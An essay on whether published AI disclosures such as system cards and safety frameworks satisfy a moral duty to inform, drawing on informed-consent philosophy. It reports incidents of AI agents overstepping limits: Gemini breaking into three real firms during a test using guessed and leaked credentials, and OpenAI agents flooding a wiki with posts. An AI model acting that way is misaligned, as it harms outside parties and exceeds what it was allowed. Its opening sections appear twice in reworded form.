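# Whether mandated disclosure meets the duty to inform people about AI risk

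## What the duty to inform is and which AI documents are meant to meet it

The duty to inform is the moral duty of a party who knows about a hazard to tell the people exposed to it. Doctors owe it to patients and manufacturers owe it to customers. Legislators have recently begun to treat frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, as owing something similar to the public. They usually require the developer to publish certain documents on its website, which readers must interpret for themselves. Most of the people the hazards could affect will probably never open those documents, and many who did would not understand them. Whether publication still meets the duty under those conditions is primarily a moral question and secondarily a legal one.

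### Who knows what

An epistemic asymmetry exists when one party knows, or can find out, facts that matter to another party who cannot find them out alone. For example, suppose engineers at a company that makes electric heaters have found that a heater's plug overheats after about six hours on the highest setting. A customer in the shop cannot learn this without running the test herself, and it matters to her because, if she knew, she would either switch the heater off at night or buy a different one.

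Disclosure of AI incidents can be less orderly. In May 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, gave Google's Gemini model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally left the test environment connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in a public repository. Irregular told the AI companies concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026).

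So for roughly seven weeks Google knew something about its model that a firm with carelessly stored passwords might have wanted to know, and that such a firm had no way of discovering. (Before late July Google may not have known either. It was still far better placed to find out than anyone outside, which is why the definition covers what a party can find out as well as what it already knows.)

Google informed the federal authorities and the three companies its model had hacked, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. It argued against telling everyone else on the grounds that the model had done no damage and had stopped each time once it identified the systems as real, so the episode resembled a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security holes. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor,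 disagreed. He thought the problem was that models were leaving their bounds and carrying out actual attacks. Both sides could accept the same facts, but they disagree about how much those facts matter to people the model did not hack and therefore, I think, about who was owed the information.

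## What the duty to inform is and which AI documents are meant to meet it

The duty to inform is the moral duty of a party who knows about a hazard to tell the people exposed to it. Doctors owe it to patients, and manufacturers owe it to customers. Legislators have recently begun to treat frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, as owing a similar duty to the public. They usually require a developer to publish certain documents on its website, and leave readers to interpret them. Most of the people the hazards could affect will probably never open those documents, and many who did would not understand them. Whether publication still meets the duty is primarily a moral question, though also a legal one.

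### Who knows what

An epistemic asymmetry exists when one party knows, or can find out, facts that matter to another party who cannot find them out alone. For example, engineers at a company that makes electric heaters have found that the plug overheats after about six hours on the highest setting. A customer in the shop can see the price and feel the weight, but she cannot learn about the plug without running the test herself. The fact matters to her because, if she knew, she would either switch the heater off at night or buy another one.

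The AI version can be messier. In May 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, gave Google's Gemini model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally left an internet connection open. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in public. Irregular told Google in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September and, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

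So for roughly seven weeks Google knew something about its model that a firm with carelessly stored passwords might have wanted to know, and that such a firm had no way of discovering. (Before late July Google may not have known either. It was still far better placed to find out than anyone who had no part in the test, which is why the definition covers what a party can find out as well as what it already knows.)

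The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google told the three companies and the federal authorities about the episode. The reason it gave for not telling everyone else was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time once it recognised the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security holes. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, disagreed because models were leaving their bounds and carrying out actual attacks. Both sides could accept the same facts, but they differ over how much those facts matter, which largely determines whether Google owed them to anyone beyond the three companies.

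The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes the same pattern across the industry. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. Independent researchers cannot fill the gap by building their own leading model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use.

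### Why knowing creates a duty

Many people hold that someone in this position must inform others, though they disagree about why. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and the waste injures a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site. The pedestrian's choice of route does not by itself excuse the officials. It also matters whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to reduce the danger, and publicised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives seven lines of argument for requiring a patient's informed consent, including protection, autonomy, trust and non-domination (the idea that nobody should be at another's mercy). Some of these fit AI better than others, since the companies that Gemini entered, unlike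 a patient offered an operation, had nothing to refuse. But one can accept that the duty exists without deciding which argument best supports it.

The duty to disclose covers only what it is reasonable to expect a person to be aware of. Dougherty illustrates this limit with two researchers who each give a patient a radium enema. The one working in 1900 does not know that radium is dangerous, and neither does anyone else. The one working in 2000 knows and does not tell the patient, so only that researcher breaches the duty. Frontier developers fall between these cases. Bengio and colleagues note that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, and that developers cannot always foresee what a newly trained model will do. A developer cannot disclose a dangerous ability that no test has found, but it can disclose that pre-release tests miss things.

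### What publication can do

Mandated disclosure is a legal rule that makes one party give or publish information and leaves others to use it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a recent example. In a committee analysis of an earlier version, State Assembly staff called it a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to secure safety and accountability. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the enacted law with ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment, and asks whether regulation built on disclosure deals adequately with catastrophic risk. Whether disclosure makes people safer is a separate question from whether it gives them what the developer owes them, because a law could reduce a danger without informing anyone, or inform people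 who have no way to reduce it.

To discharge a duty is to do everything it requires. Complying with a legal duty does not always discharge a moral one. Similarly, a borrower who pays the full amount on a bank statement that understates the debt still owes the difference.

Much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from failing to distinguish between making facts *available* and making them *usable*. Facts are available if anyone who looks can obtain them, and usable if the people the document is for can find them, understand them and apply them to a decision. If a heater company puts its engineers' test report in an online archive, the temperature of the plug is available. A tag on the cord telling the owner to switch off after five hours makes that fact usable, even though it doesn't mention a temperature.

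For AI, the gap between a full record and a short label is large. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details take expert judgment to interpret, and that public information seldom gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether its results apply in other settings. California's legislators did little to narrow that gap. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and leaves developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

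A document can also make its author *answerable* by putting claims on record, under a name and a date, so that others can later hold the author to them. Dougherty treats this as a reason for disclosure in its own right. Medical researchers declare who funds them partly because this openness constrains professionals' power over patients and protects patients from malpractice, and it can do so whether or not a given patient takes in the funder's name. A long technical document that no member of the public finishes could therefore make a developer answerable even if nearly everyone exposed to its models learns nothing from it. People who defend publication often seem to have answerability in mind, while people who call it a sham are usually thinking of usability, so both can be right about the same document.

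### The documents

A **system card** is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. It grew out of the model card, a shorter standard summary, and developers still use both names. Bengio and colleagues say it usually includes the results of tests before release, basic details of how the developer trained the model, and the model's possible limitations. The developer writes it and chooses most of what goes in. It isn't addressed to a particular audience, so customers, journalists, rival companies, academic researchers and officials all get the same text.

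A **safety framework** describes how a developer plans to test for severe risks across its models and what it will do about them. Much of it consists of if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and restrict access. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These began as voluntary documents, but the law has started to change who they are for. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) alongside its existing Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It also has sections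 on incident response and the allocation of responsibility inside the company. A regulator could check these sections against a statute, but an ordinary ChatGPT user would probably have little use for them.

The term **transparency report** has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for a company's account of its risk management in general, such as the reports that at least 20 developers have published under a voluntary G7 scheme. California's statutory transparency report covers one model, and the developer must publish it by the day it releases that model. The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results,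 and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may include all this in its system card instead of publishing a separate report.

An **incident report** records something that went wrong or nearly did. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as incidents both events that caused harm and events that could have. California's category of "critical safety incident" is much narrower. Based on press reports, the Gemini break-ins do not seem to qualify, since they injured nobody and there is no suggestion that the model deceived Google to get round its controls. Developers report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary. Oddly, the law requires "a short and plain statement" in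 these confidential reports but not in the documents that developers publish on their websites.

Developers largely decide for themselves whether to tell the public about incidents outside the statutory categories. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts is not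 clearly either. Later that month OpenAI published its own reporting framework, with six examples of misbehaviour that Anews says it had not disclosed before.

### The question, and an order for answering it

Suppose a developer has published every document the law requires, on time and without false statements, but almost none of the people exposed to its models understand those documents. Does the developer still owe those people anything?

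The supposition excludes lying and concealment, which are wrong on any view. It also excludes facts that the law never required the developer to publish, which may well include the Gemini break-ins. That leaves the gap between what a developer honestly publishes and what people know. If the answer is yes, the law is not necessarily bad, because legislators can have good reasons to enforce less than morality demands.

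A person judging a particular disclosure would do well to proceed in this order:

1. Fix the standard. The duty might require that people understand, or only that they have a fair chance to, and surveys of readers cannot decide between the two.
2. Look at the evidence on who reads the documents and what they take from them.
3. Ask, for each important fact, who could do something with it. A warning that nobody can act on needs a different defence from one that would change what a hospital buys.
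4. Examine the document itself: where the important facts are, how the developer has worded uncertain results, whether there is a usable summary, and whether anyone has tried it out on the people it is for.
5. Find out whether expert readers are passing the content on to everyone else, and whether outsiders can check the claims.
6. Check that the developer's statements are specific enough for someone to hold it to them in a few years' time.
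7. Compare the law with the results. Taking the statute first would quietly turn whatever it happens to require into the standard.

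## Does the duty require understanding or a fair opportunity to understand?

Philosophers have debated this question most closely in medicine, where researchers have long known that many people do not understand what they sign. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. The survey found that 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Almost two thirds did not recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If consent requires understanding, many of those trials went ahead without consent, but most of the researchers may have done nothing wrong if patients needed only a fair chance to understand.

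The medical argument is about *valid* consent, which means consent that releases someone from a duty. A surgeon who operates without it wrongs the patient. Frontier developers don't ask the public for consent, so the medical answer cannot be applied directly to them. But the same problem can arise in both cases when someone who knows about a risk describes it to someone who does not understand the description.

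### Understanding as a requirement

In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat consent as an autonomous authorization. As Dougherty summarizes the argument, a patient cannot autonomously authorize an operation unless she understands what it is, what it is for, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. It doesn't matter where she learned this. A heart surgeon who needs a heart operation may already know it, in which case her own surgeon doesn't need to tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such cases as evidence that the point of disclosure is comprehension, because disclosure seems unnecessary when the patient already understands.

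This has appeal outside hospitals too. An owner who cannot read the language on a heater's warning tag will leave the heater on all night just as she would if there were no tag.

If the duty requires understanding, much ordinary practice fails to meet it. Dougherty points out that if no feasible reform would get every patient to understand, insisting on understanding would shut off valuable treatment and research. Experts who endorse the requirement also tend to back away from it. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on a list of facts people must understand before donating to a biobank, a store of samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors still missed some of these facts after a review and a second test. On several items, over 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away the people who had missed them. Millum and Bromwich think this reluctance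 is sound, but it is fairly weak evidence against the requirement, since people who work in research have reasons to want a standard that volunteers can meet.

### A fair chance as enough

If a doctor gives a simple explanation that the patient could follow if she tried, and the patient doesn't try, it is hard to say what the doctor has done wrong. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer generalize this idea and hold that consent is good enough if the person asking for it treats the person giving it fairly.

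Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, describes Ellen, a patient who agrees to a routine procedure after declining a fair opportunity to learn about it. Her consent seems to permit the procedure, even if it is odd to call it informed. Jansen thinks that medical care and medical research need different models of consent, and Ellen's case helps to show why. A research volunteer might also decline a fair opportunity to learn about a study. If a researcher who knows she is uninformed should not enrol her, the fair-opportunity view has difficulty explaining why, because she had the same opportunity as Ellen. Faden and Beauchamp can explain it easily because they require understanding.

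A doctor treats Ellen for her own sake, while a researcher seeks knowledge. Jansen notes that a researcher can exploit participants even in pursuit of a goal as valuable as fighting disease. A frontier developer looks more like the researcher, at least in relation to people who never use its products, because it exposes them to hazards for purposes other than their care.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan also thinks a fair attempt is enough. Researchers must aim at comprehension, but they need only take reasonable steps towards it, not do "whatever it takes to ensure comprehension". The volunteer must still understand what consenting means and roughly what will happen, such as injections. But as Millum and Bromwich (2018) point out in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, his argument concerns trials that independent reviewers have judged to be worth the risk for the participant's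 own benefit. In those trials, he sees no more reason to worry about people who agree without understanding than about people who refuse without understanding. People exposed to a frontier model rarely have such a review done on their behalf. The developer assesses the model itself, sometimes with outside help, and nobody has to certify that the risk to a particular bystander is worth taking for her own good. Sreenivasan's argument therefore gives developers a weaker defence than it gives medical researchers.

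### Disclosure as a limit on control

In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients after describing the injection as a skin test for immunity. The researchers believed the cells were harmless and that the word "cancer" would only frighten people. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that by choosing which facts the patients could weigh, the researchers took over a decision that belonged to the patients. They call this fraudulent disclosure, even when the motive is kind.

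Their main argument compares two researchers testing a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only about A and B, and discloses both. The other knows about A, B and C, but discloses only A and B. Both add that there may be unknown risks, and neither has been careless. Their volunteers understand the same things, yet only the first researcher's volunteer seems to have given valid consent. The difference therefore has to come from the gap between what each researcher knows and what she says. This is a good argument that disclosure has a purpose besides producing understanding, but it would take a separate argument to show that understanding is unnecessary.

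Millum and Bromwich ask what someone must understand to consent at all. They answer that he must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is agreeing to. If a patient agrees to let a doctor draw his blood, thinking she is an artist who wants to sketch it, he has not consented to the needle. If he knows about the needle but not about the risk of infection, he has still consented to a blood test. On their account, the doctor must disclose risks and purposes, but the patient does not have to understand them to consent. They argue in their 2021 article that a doctor or researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

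She must also give the other person a fair opportunity to understand it. For Bromwich and Millum this means being willing and able to explain the facts in a way she reasonably thinks the person could follow, and making that willingness known. Their cases show how much this does and does not require:

- Dawn, who has asthma, receives a consent form as easy to read as an advertisement. She gets bored after two minutes, goes back to the television, and later tells the doctor that it all seems straightforward. Her consent may be perfectly valid.
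- Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease, hears from an enthusiastic researcher that phenylephrine is well tolerated in "healthies" but may block "transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart". She cannot tell whether the study is safe for her. The researcher has stated the facts and still failed to disclose them.
- Dr Singh learns at a conference that patients very often mistake research for treatment, and goes on enrolling them exactly as before. Her old explanations may have been adequate until then. They stop being adequate once she knows that they are likely to mislead.

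Dr Singh's case matters most for published documents, because it makes the standard depend partly on evidence about readers. A speaker who has good reason to believe that her audience misunderstands her, and who could use a better method, does not give them a fair opportunity to understand if she keeps using the old one.

Millum and Bromwich also think understanding matters when the stakes are high. In one case they discuss, Billy, who has epilepsy, stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of an experimental brain implant. He may know enough to give valid consent, but they agree that it seems wrong to enrol him. They argue that researchers have a further duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as people have more to lose. Researchers should therefore sometimes test what a volunteer has understood.

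### Why Dougherty keeps both conditions

Dougherty begins with Scanlon's pedestrian, who took a shortcut across the waste site. The officials had duties to put her in a good enough position to choose, which Dougherty calls facilitative duties. If their failure in these duties explains why she took the shortcut, they cannot justify her injury by saying that she chose to walk there. This is the **Facilitative Duty Principle**, and it also covers consent. A surgeon who does not mention that removing a prostate causes sterility cannot rely on the signature of a patient who would have refused had he known.

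The word "explains" matters because a patient who would have signed anyway can complain that the surgeon was negligent, but not that the surgeon's silence produced his consent.

A facilitative duty is a duty to take reasonable steps, so fulfilling it can still leave some people ignorant. Dougherty describes two ways their consent can stand despite this. Under the first, the **Voluntary Ignorance Principle**, a listener who chooses not to learn a fact that the speaker has properly disclosed still gives valid consent, at least for some facts. Suppose the officials put up a sign that begins with "Warning" and then lists the dangers, and the pedestrian stops reading after the first word. She can't blame them for what she missed. Dougherty compares her to people who tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions. He says they take responsibility for their ignorance when the terms are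 "of reasonable length".

The **Assumed Risk Principle** covers someone who tries to understand a fact, fails, and knowingly goes ahead. One objection is that a novice diver who doesn't know that deep water exerts pressure seems unable to accept the risks of that pressure. Dougherty replies that a person can know roughly how likely something bad is, and how bad it would be, without knowing what it is. For example, a patient may understand that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects even if the doctor never manages to explain what they are.

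So far, Dougherty's account is a fair-opportunity view with some limits. Dougherty then adds the **Absolute Position Principle**, which is about how well placed a person is to choose, regardless of what anyone could have done to help her. If a surgeon watches a patient sign while a third party holds a gun to his head, the surgeon cannot rely on the signature, even if she cannot stop the gunman. A patient's severe ignorance can also prevent the surgeon from relying on his signature.

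He supports this with an example called No Shared Language. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. She can wait for engineers who would free him safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills him. Or she can prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush his foot. They share no language. She manages to suggest moving him through gestures, and he gives a thumbs-up.

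The medic has taken every reasonable step, so she has discharged her duty to disclose. But the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, so Dougherty concludes that his thumbs-up is not valid consent. The medic must instead do what is in his best interests. He must understand the risk for his consent to be valid, even though she has no duty to disclose it, because she can't. Other facts should be disclosed but need not be understood for consent to be valid. For example, the exact nature of a drug's minor side effects might help a patient decide, so a doctor should mention them if nothing counts against doing so, but a patient who forgets them has still consented. Dougherty treats disclosure and understanding as separate conditions because neither set of facts contains the other.

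Millum and Bromwich could resist this conclusion. The refugee knows he is agreeing to be moved, which seems to be enough for permission on their account, and they could explain whatever is wrong by the medic's duty of care. The question is whether ignorance of a grave risk cancels a permission or only makes it wrong to act on it. Either way, the medic can't treat the thumbs-up as settling whether she may move him.

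### From patients to people exposed to AI

Dougherty does not discuss AI, so applying his principles to it goes beyond what he claims. He does intend them to cover more than consent, since the pedestrian gives nobody permission for anything. But the pedestrian could have avoided the danger by walking around the site, and someone harmed by AI may not have that option. Suppose a stranger's AI agent breaks into a hospital's records and publishes a patient's file. The patient never chose the model, and reading everything written about it would not have protected her. By contrast, a second hospital that is considering the same model for scheduling its wards can read the documents and decline to buy it.

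Dougherty's principles apply to the buyer with little change. If the developer obscured a known problem and the hospital would otherwise have refused the model, the developer cannot answer a complaint by saying that the hospital chose it. But if the developer explained the problem properly and the hospital's managers did not bother to read the explanation, they are responsible for their own ignorance.

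The principles apply to the patient to different degrees. The Facilitative Duty Principle still gives her a little protection, because a developer cannot blame her for neglecting a precaution that it should have told her about. The Voluntary Ignorance Principle answers only the complaint that nobody told her. It does not excuse the break-in itself, because ignoring a warning can shift responsibility only for a harm that the warning would have helped her avoid, and this warning would not have helped. The Assumed Risk Principle does not apply to her because she never agreed to take on any risk.

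Even the buyer may find it hard to assume the risk, because Dougherty's reply to the diver objection depends on knowing roughly how large the risk is. Developers often cannot tell buyers this, because their pre-release tests can miss a lot. A buyer who learns only that the model might do something unexpected knows little more than that a risk exists.

The Absolute Position Principle applies to both of them and probably matters most. If a developer has tried everything reasonable and still cannot get a risk across to the public, it is in the same position as the medic: it has an excuse for not having informed people, but it cannot treat their going along with the model as permission. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that releasing the model is in the public's interest, but that is a claim about benefits, which other people can dispute. The medic's situation was also more urgent, since the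 shelter could fall at any moment, while a developer can usually delay a release.

Dougherty adds that a refusal can carry moral weight even when the person has less information than consent requires. If the refugee had given a thumbs-down, the medic would have found it harder to justify moving him, however little the refugee knew. Likewise, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that doctors may not force surgery on a competent adult who refuses it, even if the refusal rests on a simple misunderstanding. By analogy, badly informed opposition to a model might count against its release, even though badly informed calm does not count in favour of it. The analogy calls for caution, because a patient who refuses surgery decides only about his own body, whereas people who object to a model are also deciding for those who want to use it.

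### Silence, and three hundred pages

A developer that has published its documents can cite people's continued use of its models, and the lack of objections, in its defence only if poor disclosure doesn't explain their behaviour. Suppose a system card mentions on page 212 that the model sometimes uses passwords it was never given, and customers continue to let the model into their company accounts. If a clear notice would have led them to restrict its access, the developer cannot cite their continued use. If they would have carried on regardless, they can at most complain of negligence.

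Usually nobody knows whether customers who say nothing have understood the risk, and the developer is better placed than they are to find out. It could show some of them a clear notice and see whether they change anything. Until it has evidence of that sort, it isn't entitled to assume that they understood.

It is also doubtful that silence expresses a choice. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient does not protest, a well-known convention makes his silence a form of consent. Some writers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia call it fraudulent to presume consent without such a convention. There is no convention that failing to object to a company's web page means accepting what the page describes.

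Dougherty's principle allows the reply that people could have read a document only if the document is of reasonable length, and he gives no number. At two minutes a page, a 300-page system card would take ten hours to read, and someone who uses several models would have to start again with each release. A customer would not be responsible for missing a clause in the middle of contract terms that took ten hours to read, and it is hard to see why a safety document should be different. Ten hours may be reasonable for the buyer's technical staff before they connect a model to patients' records, so the same document can give them a fair opportunity to understand the risks without giving one to other readers.

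The length of the whole document also matters less than the length of the part a reader needs. If three clear pages at the front told customers what the model does with passwords, the other 297 would be no obstacle, and a customer who skipped those three pages would be in Dawn's position.

A developer still seems to have a duty to write the three pages, even if they too will go unread. Dougherty considers a researcher who hands out no information sheets because she believes that her subjects never read them. He thinks she fails in her duty, even though she isn't controlling or defrauding anyone, and he uses the case to argue that Bromwich and Millum put too much weight on control. He seems to be right about this, because a careless document can wrong its readers without manipulating them.

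### A duty that someone can perform

The best argument for requiring only a fair opportunity to understand is that a speaker cannot control how much effort a listener makes. A developer could write an excellent notice, translate it, test it, and send it to every customer, and some would still delete it unread. If the duty required customers to understand, this developer would breach it, as would one that published nothing. Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, so Bromwich and Millum insist that a speaker must be able to fulfill any duty to disclose.

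A developer could always meet a duty to ensure understanding by withholding a model until everyone exposed to it understands the risks. But that would let one inattentive person block the release, and the same standard would have kept most medicines off the market. Dougherty makes a similar point about consent, that a bar can be too low to protect people or so high that it denies them things worth having.

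So the duty to inform is best read as a duty to give people a fair opportunity to understand. This is less than Faden and Beauchamp require for consent, but much more than publication. The developer has to state the facts it knows, or ought to know, that could matter to the people concerned, in a form they could follow with effort that is reasonable for them. It also has to change the form when it learns that they are misreading it. What else it must do depends on the stakes, as with Billy. A developer could take all of these steps, so the argument from performability can't excuse it from any of them. A developer that has published honestly and completely therefore still owes something to the people it should be informing if it knows that most of them cannot follow what it published.

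Tying the duty to what a developer knows about its readers need not reward the developer for not finding out. Bromwich and Millum address the same problem with facts about a drug. They distinguish a researcher who is merely ignorant from one who chooses not to learn something she has reason to think would matter to a volunteer. The second researcher is controlling the volunteer's decision just as if she had withheld the fact. A developer that declines to check whether anyone understands its warnings, because it suspects that people don't, is in much the same position.

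## Publishing information compared with communicating it

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill (2007), in *Information and communication*, a chapter of their book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that a distorted picture of information leads people to feel they have informed others when they have only made facts available. They blame this picture for much of the trouble with medical consent. A developer that has put a 300-page system card on its website can easily feel the same way, because anyone can now get facts that used to be inside the company.

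### Stuff and acts

On the **conduit and container model**, information is something that a document contains, a channel carries and a reader receives. Manson and O'Neill call it "quasi-spatial semantic stuff", meaning that it is about the world but can be held and handed over as if it took up space. The metaphor is older than their book. Grady's *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited* credits Michael Reddy with originally presenting it in 1979 and describes it as a mental link between communicating and sending packages.

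Describing communication as the delivery of information is harmless in most conversation. It causes trouble when someone uses it to decide whether a speaker has met her duty to inform, because it implies that she has done so once the information arrives and that everyone who receives it gets the same thing from it.

On the **agency model**, informing is something one person does for another, like warning or advising. It can fail if the speaker ignores the norms for doing it, of which Manson and O'Neill emphasise intelligibility, relevance, accuracy and honesty. A sentence is intelligible or relevant only to particular readers. Checking every number in a system card tests its accuracy, the only one of these norms a developer can check without considering its readers or its own motives.

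People who picture a document as a container of information tend to forget that what readers learn from it depends on what they already know. A security researcher learns a lot from a model's score on a "capture-the-flag suite", while a nurse may not know that capture-the-flag is a hacking exercise. De Roubaix (2017), in *Dare we rethink informed consent?*, objects that the container metaphor makes informing look passive, when patients have to work out for themselves what the doctor's words mean for them.

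Readers also draw conclusions from what a document leaves out. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* discusses Craig, whose doctor gives him many reasons to adopt assistive technologies and mentions no downsides. Craig can reasonably conclude that there are none worth mentioning. Similarly, an AI developer could mislead a nurse without writing anything false. If its system card has ten pages on biological weapons and nothing on invented drug doses, she might conclude that the developer had looked for invented doses and found none.

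The conduit metaphor also reduces the speaker to the source of a message. Manson and O'Neill say that it highlights the message and hides the act of communicating. But people usually take on commitments when they tell others something. If a company puts a tag on a heater's cord telling the owner to switch it off after five hours, the company is vouching that the heater can safely run that long, and she has grounds for complaint if the plug melts after three. The engineers' test report in the online archive gives her no such assurance, even if the company used the same readings to write the tag.

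### O'Neill on transparency

O'Neill has made a related criticism of transparency rules. For about 25 years British governments had tried to replace professional "club" cultures, which ran on trust, with accountability and openness. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004), O'Neill asks whether a duty to be transparent is more than a duty to disclose, which leaves out genuine communication. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she observes that the public apparently trusted many British institutions less after transparency requirements were imposed on them. She allows that the evidence of declining trust may be misleading, so it is a puzzle for supporters of transparency but hardly proof that transparency does harm.

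People who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth, and head teachers and employers may write references too bland to be useful. Onora O'Neill made this point in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes at length. People who write system cards have some of the same incentives, because they write one text for every kind of reader, and the wording that is safest to show all of them may not tell any of them much.

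### The Royal Society's tests

O'Neill also sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which is about how scientists should share research data. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, cites her for the claim that "mere disclosure of data has very little value per se". It asks that data be:

- accessible, so that people can readily find them;
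- intelligible to those who want to understand or scrutinise them, which means different accounts for different audiences, since specialists in one field may not follow specialists in another;
- assessable, so that people can judge how far to believe a claim, for instance by seeing whether it is speculation and who funded the work (independent checking takes more than this);
- usable, so that others can reuse them, often for purposes the original scientists did not have.

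"Usable" has a narrower meaning here than it has for a warning tag. The Royal Society mainly wants other scientists to be able to do something new with the data. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a model does not plan to do that, so the first three tests matter more to her than the fourth.

Whether data pass these tests depends on who is reading. In May 2011 an unusual strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg, eventually affecting about 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Scientists in Shenzhen, working with colleagues in Hamburg, released a draft of its genome under an open licence. Specialists on four continents assembled the genome within 24 hours and filed two dozen reports on it within a week. The release was close to a pure deposit, and it worked extremely well because the people who needed the genome already knew how to use it, but it would not have helped a patient in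 Hamburg who wanted to know what was safe to eat.

A legal right to data does not guarantee communication either. The Royal Society criticises climate researchers at the University of East Anglia for ignoring repeated requests for the data behind their publications, which forced people to use the Freedom of Information Act. But it also thinks the Act works badly for both sides. Applicants usually receive material without its context and in a format that is hard to analyse, and the procedure gives them little chance to talk to the scientists who hold the data.

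### One finding written twice

Consider an invented sentence in the style of a system card:

> With mitigations disabled, the model exhibited out-of-scope credential use in 3.5% of agentic rollouts, compared with 1.0% for its predecessor.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and *agentic* means that the model was operating software by itself. If the developer wanted only to deposit this finding, it could improve the sentence by adding detail:

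> The model used credentials outside the scope of its task in 28 of 800 rollouts (3.5%), compared with 8 of 800 (1.0%) for its predecessor. The test covered 40 tasks with 20 rollouts each, and mitigations were disabled. Transcripts and scoring rules are attached.

Now suppose the developer is writing to the IT manager of a hospital, who is deciding whether to let the model draw up the ward rosters:

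> In 28 of 800 test runs, this model came across passwords and used them without permission, compared with 8 of 800 for the previous version. We had switched our safeguards off for these tests, and we have not measured how often it happens with them on. If you connect the model to your rostering system, we advise keeping it away from anywhere that staff store passwords to patient records. We will write to you if later tests change this advice.

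The manager doesn't need to know what a rollout is to understand the letter. She is also less likely to conclude from "mitigations disabled" that the problem goes away once the safeguards are on, because the developer admits in the letter that it doesn't know whether it does. The developer has also given her advice and promised to correct it. If it learns in March that the advice is wrong and says nothing until June, she can object that it broke its promise, not just that it left out a statistic.

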